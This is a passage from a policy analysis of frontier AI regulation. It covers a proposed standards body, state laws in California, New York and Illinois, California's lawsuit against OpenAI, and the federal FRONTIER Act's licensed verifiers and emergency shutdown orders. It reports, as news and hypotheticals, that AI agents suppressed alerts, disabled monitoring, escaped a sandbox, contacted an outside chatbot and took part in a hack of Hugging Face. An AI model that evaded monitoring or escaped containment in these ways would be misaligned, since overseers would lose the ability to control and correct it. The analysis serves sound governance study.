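Smaller developers worry about the opposite problem, that the authority would be strict with everyone except its founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A lab with billions in revenue can easily afford a month's delay and a team to prepare for the tests, but those costs might take up much of a smaller rival's budget. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups addresses part of this concern, but it does less for a company like Cohere, which could outgrow the exemption just as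 it began to compete with the labs that wrote the rules.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary body can achieve much. He pointed out that international standards for banks worked because those who ignored them faced real penalties, and he warned that a process confined to companies could give governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

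Supporters reply that the labs and their suppliers employ most of the people who can test a frontier model, and that an industry-funded body could match their salaries. It could also change a test within weeks of an incident, far faster than the European standards committees. Labs would know the tests in advance, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic had no procedure to follow when the government restricted its models and spent two weeks negotiating before it could restore access.

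The argument from expertise is the strongest of these. Speed only partly favours the FINRA model, since the SEC may take months to approve a FINRA rule. Predictability would depend on the government's restraint. TechCentral observes that a standards body would leave Washington's export-control powers in place, so officials could still block a model that had passed every test. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) instead want Congress to create a new expert agency whose duties would also cover competition and data protection.

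The authority would face a security problem that FINRA never has. It would hold, or at least have access to, unreleased models from every major lab, and it would keep detailed notes on what each could be used to attack. A foreign intelligence service would gain more by breaking into the authority than into any single lab.

### Trager's proposal for rating countries

An American authority would also struggle to reach Chinese labs, and Hassabis didn't explain how the one he proposed would compel them to submit their models. Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in December that an international standards body should judge governments and leave governments to oversee the companies.

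His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. The G7 governments created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. It assesses whether countries' laws and regulators stop money laundering, but doesn't inspect banks itself. Countries that fall short go on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then check transactions with the worst offenders more closely, or stop dealing with them, because a mistake could cost billions in fines. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

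The AI body's standards might require countries to ban models that pose severe biological risks, make labs accept outside evaluation, and closely supervise the use of AI to build better AI. Members could refuse to buy AI services from a country that didn't meet the standards, or to sell it chips and cloud computing. Trager thinks that governments could set this up within months and that China and the United States would probably join if their trading partners did. A summit would be enough to start it. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing" on AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

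Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. Anyone could find out whether the United States requires labs to report incidents without visiting California. But a government can pass such a law and never enforce it. The task force faced this problem with money laundering, and since 2013 it has rated how well a country's measures work in practice as well as whether they exist. The AI body would have some evidence of its own, since it could collect data from the companies that supply computing power and receive information directly from leading developers.

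Large countries would be harder to discipline than small ones. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but didn't grant Ukraine's request to blacklist it. Trager would rely on countries that make essential parts of the AI supply chain, such as the Netherlands, which makes chip-making machines, and South Korea, which makes memory chips. These countries would have to give up sales to their biggest customers. In December 2026, a proposal to restrict China's access to chips was already meeting opposition in the Netherlands.

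## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

A country rated under Trager's scheme would need laws that make its labs accountable to someone outside the company. The United States had no such federal law in December 2026, but California had passed a state law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Labs had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The three laws require them to do so and allow the state to fine a large lab that breaks its own framework.

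### California's SB 53

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. The group recommended a policy of "trust but verify", which the legislature followed in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The state trusts labs to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the dilemma behind this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 should give legislators evidence for better laws later.

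The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The statute's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to take these steps:

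1. It writes and publishes a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards follow, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. It reviews the framework every year.
2. Before or when it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
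4. It reports a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

If the developer skips a required step, fails to follow its framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

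California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Each lab decides which test results would signal such a risk and how to respond. Suppose a lab promises to delay any model that breaks into more than half of its test programs. If a model breaks into 60 per cent and the lab releases it, the attorney general can sue. If the lab had set the limit at 70 per cent, the same release would not have broken its promise. A lab can also loosen its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and nothing in the law prevented the change.

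The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count even if it harms nobody, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The July attack injured nobody and began in a hacking test, which helps explain why Covino and colleagues thought it probably fell below the reporting threshold.

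SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents. A lab may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger. An employee who sues need only show that the warning contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the warning. But the law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may warn, so it might not have protected the two researchers who believe OpenAI dismissed them over their communications with evaluators.

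### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 57 The RAISE Act*, it would have required labs to hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk. That would have given the courts some say over how much risk was acceptable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the duty to hold back risky models and brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two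 states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

New York still goes further than California in some respects. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives labs 72 hours to report an incident. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Large labs must register with the office, share its costs and name their main owners.

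The most important difference may be the office's power to make rules. For example, it can require more information after an incident without waiting for new legislation. The department has relevant experience, since it has required banks and insurers since 2017 to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. But the office can't block a model for being too dangerous.

### The annual audit in Illinois

SB 53 gives California few ways to find out whether a lab has followed its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois addressed this in Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), it was the first American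 law to require independent audits of frontier labs.

The law uses the same thresholds as California and New York for computing power and revenue. Large labs must register from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028 they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main terms of the audit:

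- Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The lab can pay for the work, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- The auditor needs people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety.
- The lab must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes.
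- The auditor reports whether the lab has substantially complied, explains any serious lapses and assesses its internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The lab still chooses its auditor, and the rule on financial interests may be hard to apply. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, doesn't define financial interests, so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two run a joint business group.

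Qualified auditors will be scarce. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects accountants to lack knowledge of AI safety, and AI researchers to lack auditing experience or the required independence. Cooley, another law firm, warns labs that an audit report could become evidence in a lawsuit or help regulators decide what to investigate. Such a report would be useful to the state, but that risk gives labs a reason to tell auditors as little as the law allows.

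As under the White House Accord, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the lab's promises were adequate. A lab that set its limit at 70 per cent and kept to it could pass the audit.

### One incident in three states

In 2028, a large lab operating in all three states might discover that a model used inside the company has been deceiving the monitoring system and switching off alerts. Even if nobody is hurt, the lab must report the incident if it concludes that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

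| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days, so Tuesday two weeks later | 72 hours, so Thursday | 72 hours, so Thursday |
| Who can follow up | The office reviews the report; the attorney general can investigate | The office reviews the report and can require more by rule; the attorney general can investigate | The agency and the attorney general both review the report |
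| Who can sue for a penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The lab can send nearly the same short report to all four offices, because each state asks for the date, a plain description and the reason the incident qualifies. The incident is not itself an offence, but a state can sue if the lab reports late, misleads officials or has broken its framework.

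None of the three laws lets an official order the lab to switch the model off. They also don't require the lab to warn a company attacked by its model, and they don't specify which state should lead an investigation. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, so a hospital harmed by the model would have to sue under ordinary liability law.

All three states keep incident reports confidential, but each will publish an annual summary without names. California's first is due on 1 January 2027. The laws cover so few labs that it is hard to say much about an incident without identifying the lab.

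### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most important state action over the July attack rests largely on older law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

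Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI in October. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time Bonta sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If those figures are right, the investigation uncovered far more incidents than OpenAI had publicly disclosed.

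The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI responded that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address misaligned behaviour, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

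California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, but counting each misled customer as a violation could produce a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. A court order to change its testing would be the closest any of the three states has come to using a stop power against a frontier lab, but it could take years to obtain.

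The OpenAI Foundation, whose control of the company Bonta helped preserve in 2025, is a defendant too.

### Evidence, expertise and weak promises

The best argument for the state laws is that they require labs to keep records and make claims that others can check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. States can also learn from one another. Illinois added audits, which California had left out, and a few years of results should show whether the audits find anything that company reports miss.

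It is too early to know how well the state laws work. New York's law has not taken effect, the Illinois audits have not begun, and California has published no summary of the incidents reported to it. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation, make sure that officials hear enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. They add that early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, will shape the state's approach for years.

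California must also find people who can make those decisions. Its Office of Emergency Services mostly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office has since hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-writer who had also co-led the 2025 expert group that proposed "trust but verify", joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project, went to OpenAI. The three states are competing with the labs for the same small group of specialists, and each may end up without enough of them.

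Labs write the rules they must follow, which is the weakness that more staff can't fix. A lab with a precise, demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one that promises little. Publicity offsets this somewhat because customers and journalists can compare frameworks, and New York's office may be able to insist on more detail. Only a common minimum standard would remove the advantage of promising less.

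### Licensed verifiers and a shutdown power

California took a first step towards common standards in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment (CIO Dive). One of them, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the state recognises as competent to judge AI systems. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. It will set requirements for verifiers' expertise and independence and create working groups to identify safety standards.

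The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the SB 813 verifiers "super-auditors" because they could judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. Technology trade associations opposed that bill. Neither law requires labs to hire auditors or verifiers, so demand for them has to come from customers, insurers or later legislation.

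On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to move faster, with deadlines of 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and 1 December 2027 to finish the main work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked a group of experts to consider verifiers inside labs and an emergency "kill switch". The order proposed widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include events like the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

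Virginia's legislature has commissioned a study of whether to create its own framework for verification organisations and what it would cost, according to a General Assembly notice.

The California experts' report came out on 18 November. Its four advisers included Gillian Hadfield, co-author of *Regulatory Markets*, whose proposal for licensed private regulators has much in common with the report. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describe its main recommendations:

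- The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- It would license verifiers, and could revoke a licence if they lost their independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning them to labs itself.
- Labs would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.
- Labs would have to show that they could shut down their models. If a lab refused to contain a dangerous one, the state could order it to do so.
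- The state could limit the use of AI to design new AI, and labs would have to disclose how much computing power they devoted to it.

These changes would move several of the most important decisions from the labs to the state. They would also make the shortage of expertise more serious, since an official who misread a test could shut down a harmless model or leave a dangerous one running. A shutdown order would work best against a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because a lab can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

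Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but none of the recommendations is law yet.

### The federal order against state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, a result the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a "dramatic collapse". In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with burdensome laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state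 AI laws.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one didn't deter the three states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act barely a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) points out. Illinois passed its audit law the following summer, and California added its two laws that September. New York weakened its bill, but the reason Hochul gave was that the bill was too vague.

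To get a state law struck down, the federal government would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The government could argue that the law unlawfully burdens interstate commerce. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. California's position on AI may be stronger, since several of the largest labs have their headquarters there.

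Companies have the more practical complaint that a lab operating nationally must watch for changes in each state's law. Levi and colleagues describe these laws as an emerging patchwork. However, Latham & Watkins expects labs that already comply with California's and New York's laws to need only small adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. In Massachusetts, *Amendment #166 to H5562* would copy SB 53's list of framework topics, but it will lapse unless legislators adopt it before their session ends on 5 January 2027.

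The similarities between these laws also make them easier for Congress to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus on requiring labs to write, publish and follow safety frameworks. The three states have allowed for a federal replacement. California and New York can let labs follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, which the voluntary federal review of new models does not.

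## The FRONTIER Act: private verifiers licensed by government

Illinois will let a lab choose its own auditor, who will mainly check whether the lab kept its promises. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require the largest labs to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their promises were good enough. The bill closely resembles the market of private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose.

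### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark set out an early version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It works roughly as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome. For driverless cars, this might be a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome. One might inspect a company's software, while another might monitor its cars on the road.
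3. The government requires every company in the market to hire a licensed regulator. The company chooses which one and signs a contract with it.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and checks that its clients follow them.
5. The government audits the private regulators and revokes the licence of any whose clients fall short.

Competition should attract money and talent to regulation and reward whoever finds a cheaper way to reach the outcome. In industry self-regulation, by contrast, companies choose the outcome themselves. Hadfield and Clark note that Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, has also called for a market of AI testing companies.

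They don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances. The government has to be able to tell a good private regulator from a bad one, or companies will hire whichever one has the loosest requirements.

### Three tiers of developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the three states. It then sorts them by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

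- A large frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a tier. The table applies them to three invented labs.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $18 billion | $900 million | $20 million |
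| AI spending over 36 months | $40 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Tier | Very large | Large | Frontier developer only |
| Publishes a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes and follows a safety framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| Registers, names its main owners and pays a fee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends the government regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | No |
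| Hires an independent auditor every year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a licensed verifier | Yes | No | No |

Cedar spends more than Birch but has fewer duties because it sells so little. If it kept its model to itself, it would publish nothing, since the report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. This gap matters because the OpenAI agents that caused damage in July included a research model that had not yet been released. The Commerce Department could not close the gap, since the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer, which would include Cedar.

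Cedar would still have to report accidents, and the bill defines these more broadly than California does. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts even if nobody is hurt, so the July attack would probably have qualified.

### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose Alder owns the flaw-finding model from the earlier example. The model breaks into 60 per cent of a set of test programs, and Alder's framework sets the limit at 70 per cent. Alder could pass its annual audit, which would work much as in Illinois.

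The licensed verifier would ask whether 70 per cent was a sensible limit. It would continuously assess Alder's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including for models that Alder uses only internally. It would report at least every six months. Alder would have to show it unredacted records and let it question staff. The verifier would send each report to Alder and the Commerce Department at the same time, which gives Alder less opportunity to negotiate the wording.

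If the verifier recommended a limit of 40 per cent, which would block the new model, the bill sets out what would follow:

1. Alder has 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it has done or will do.
2. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, Alder sends the department its response and the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a summary of the report and a redacted copy.

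Alder could then keep its limit at 70 per cent and release the model. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for denying access or misleading the department, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice. The department could order another assessment. It would also write minimum requirements for frameworks, and might try to use them to forbid such a high limit. Alder would probably argue that the bill lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

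Hadfield and Clark's model requires a company to follow the rules of the regulator it hires, while the FRONTIER Act would only require it to listen to its verifier and reply. This makes the verifiers weaker, but it also helps the bill avoid the constitutional limits on private power that FINRA ran into.

Unlike most AI laws, the bill sets an outcome. A lab's safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The bill defines a catastrophe using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California. Under this test, a model worth $50 billion a year could carry a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. Verifiers would have to estimate every number in the test, which also ignores who benefits and who bears the risk.

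### Getting and losing a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk. Nobody yet has tests that can ensure this, so a cautious official might license no one. In that case Alder would never have to hire a verifier, because the duty begins a year after the first licence goes to an organisation with room for clients.

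The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or failed to keep up with the technology. A verifier would also lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky. It would have a defence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab ignored.

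The bill itself sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the annual auditor than for verifiers. It has the same bans as Illinois on auditors' financial interests and on fees that depend on the audit's result. It leaves the rules for verifiers mostly to the Commerce Department, which must at least require verifiers to disclose their funding and check their own staff for ties to the industry. The bill doesn't limit how much a verifier can earn from one lab or require labs to change verifiers after a few years.

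The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers and on the barriers to entering the market. It could recommend changes but not make them.

### When leniency pays

Alder would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. The figures in the following example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose a verifier makes $10 million a year in profit from each client. A strict verifier keeps one client, while a lenient one attracts two more, earning an extra $20 million a year. Losing the licence would cost either of them $100 million in future profits. The lenient verifier can therefore expect to earn more than the strict one unless its yearly chance of losing the licence is above 20 per cent.

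| | Extra profit from leniency | Yearly chance of losing the licence | Expected cost | Net result of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a catastrophe exposes the verifier | $20 million | 3% | $3 million | Gains $17 million |
| Officials occasionally repeat its tests | $20 million | 15% | $15 million | Gains $5 million |
| Officials often repeat its tests | $20 million | 30% | $30 million | Loses $10 million |
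| Officials assign verifiers to labs | None | 1% | $1 million | Loses $1 million |

The bill does most to raise the chance that a sloppy verifier gets caught. Officials could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, demand its unredacted reports and supporting files, and revoke its licence for sloppy work without waiting for a disaster. But the bill doesn't set quotas for using these powers. A department short of testers, or friendly to the industry, might order very few repeat assessments and leave the market in the first row of the table.

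The bill does less about the extra profit. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could stop a verifier from selling other services to its clients, but the FRONTIER Act lets labs choose their verifiers, so a lab could still look for a more lenient one. Assigning verifiers, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors, would prevent this.

One clause reduces the risk a verifier takes by being lenient. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only if they proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A bank could not sue over a $2 billion loss. There is a case for this protection, since few organisations would take on the work if one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But it makes losing the licence nearly the only penalty a verifier faces, and a large consultancy could probably lose its licence and carry on with its other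 business.

A shortage of verifiers would weaken the threat further. If there were only three, closing one would force its clients to compete for places at the other two, and officials might tolerate poor work to avoid that.

#### Why a clean record proves little

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification in several states, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Accountability for outcomes works well when bad outcomes are common. A regulator can compare two companies' car crashes after a few months, but AI catastrophes have so far been too rare to compare.

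Suppose a lab with a strict verifier has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lab with a lenient one has a 1 per cent chance. Over ten years, the first lab has about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the second about 90 per cent. If an official initially thought a lab was equally likely to have either kind of verifier, ten years without a catastrophe should raise the probability that its verifier was strict from 50 per cent to only about 51. Showing from results alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent would take about 300 lab-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for five labs.

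Officials could count smaller incidents instead, such as agents escaping from a sandbox. There are many more of these, as California's complaint against OpenAI suggests. However, a verifier that searches the logs carefully will find more escapes than a lenient one, so its clients could look less safe. Officials would do better to judge how verifiers work, for instance by hiding a known fault in a test model and seeing who finds it. The government would have to hire technical staff to do this, and the market was supposed to reduce the need for them.

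### Emergency orders and the courts

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that thought one of its client's models had reached that point would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The procedure would then run like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order. The lab gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
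2. The lab has ten days to request a hearing, in which the department must show adequate evidence. The Secretary decides the outcome within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.
4. The lab can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal. The order stays in force in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

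Judges could not review a provisional order until the final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A lab could therefore lose 45 days of sales before any judge looked at the evidence, and the only hearing in that time would be held by the department that issued the order. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

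The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose. Officials used export controls against Anthropic in June, but gave other reasons. A lab would get a timetable, written reasons and the right to appeal in court.

Fathom reads the word "imminent" narrowly and wants the government to have tools for making companies close gaps earlier. The bill's definition is looser than the word suggests, because it covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A bold Secretary might argue that Alder's refusal to lower its limit already created such a risk. A court might agree, but few officials would want to shut down a major product on such an uncertain reading.

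### From the June draft to the November revisions

The FRONTIER Act began as the first part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that they split the draft into 11 bills because up to eight House committees would have had to consider it as a single bill. The sponsors also changed the safety provisions substantially. The table draws on the July text and on two accounts of the draft, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive.

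| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Very large developers only |
| What the verifier checks | Both compliance and adequacy, twice a year | Adequacy, continuously; a separate auditor checks compliance |
| Who grants licences | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre | The new Under Secretary |
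| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws displaced | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | New duties in three subject areas, with no end date |

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists a section in the June draft that protects whistleblowers from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act has no such section, though it would probably leave California's whistleblower protections in place.

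Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was the most contentious part of the draft. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, according to Roll Call (2026), including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

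The July bill displaces less state law. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" exempts duties that states created before the Act, but the clause also stops states from enforcing such duties, which suggests that it would displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their general laws, so California could still have sued OpenAI for public nuisance. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue for federal penalties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

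The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that argues for one national rulebook, estimated that preempting state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly in taxes from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general (states passed 131 in 2025), so it is weak evidence for the benefit of replacing a few safety laws that affect only the biggest developers.

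On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. The revisions would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a lab to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That last power would let the department make Alder lower its limit before an emergency. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month, so it was unclear what evidence officials would need or how a lab could appeal.

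### Supporters, critics and prospects

Fathom and the consumer group Public Knowledge support the bill. OpenAI's lobbyists back some of its provisions, according to a Washington Examiner report cited in Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to support them. It and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so adapting to a federal law built on those laws would cost the two companies relatively little. As first introduced, the bill would also have protected them from stricter state laws.

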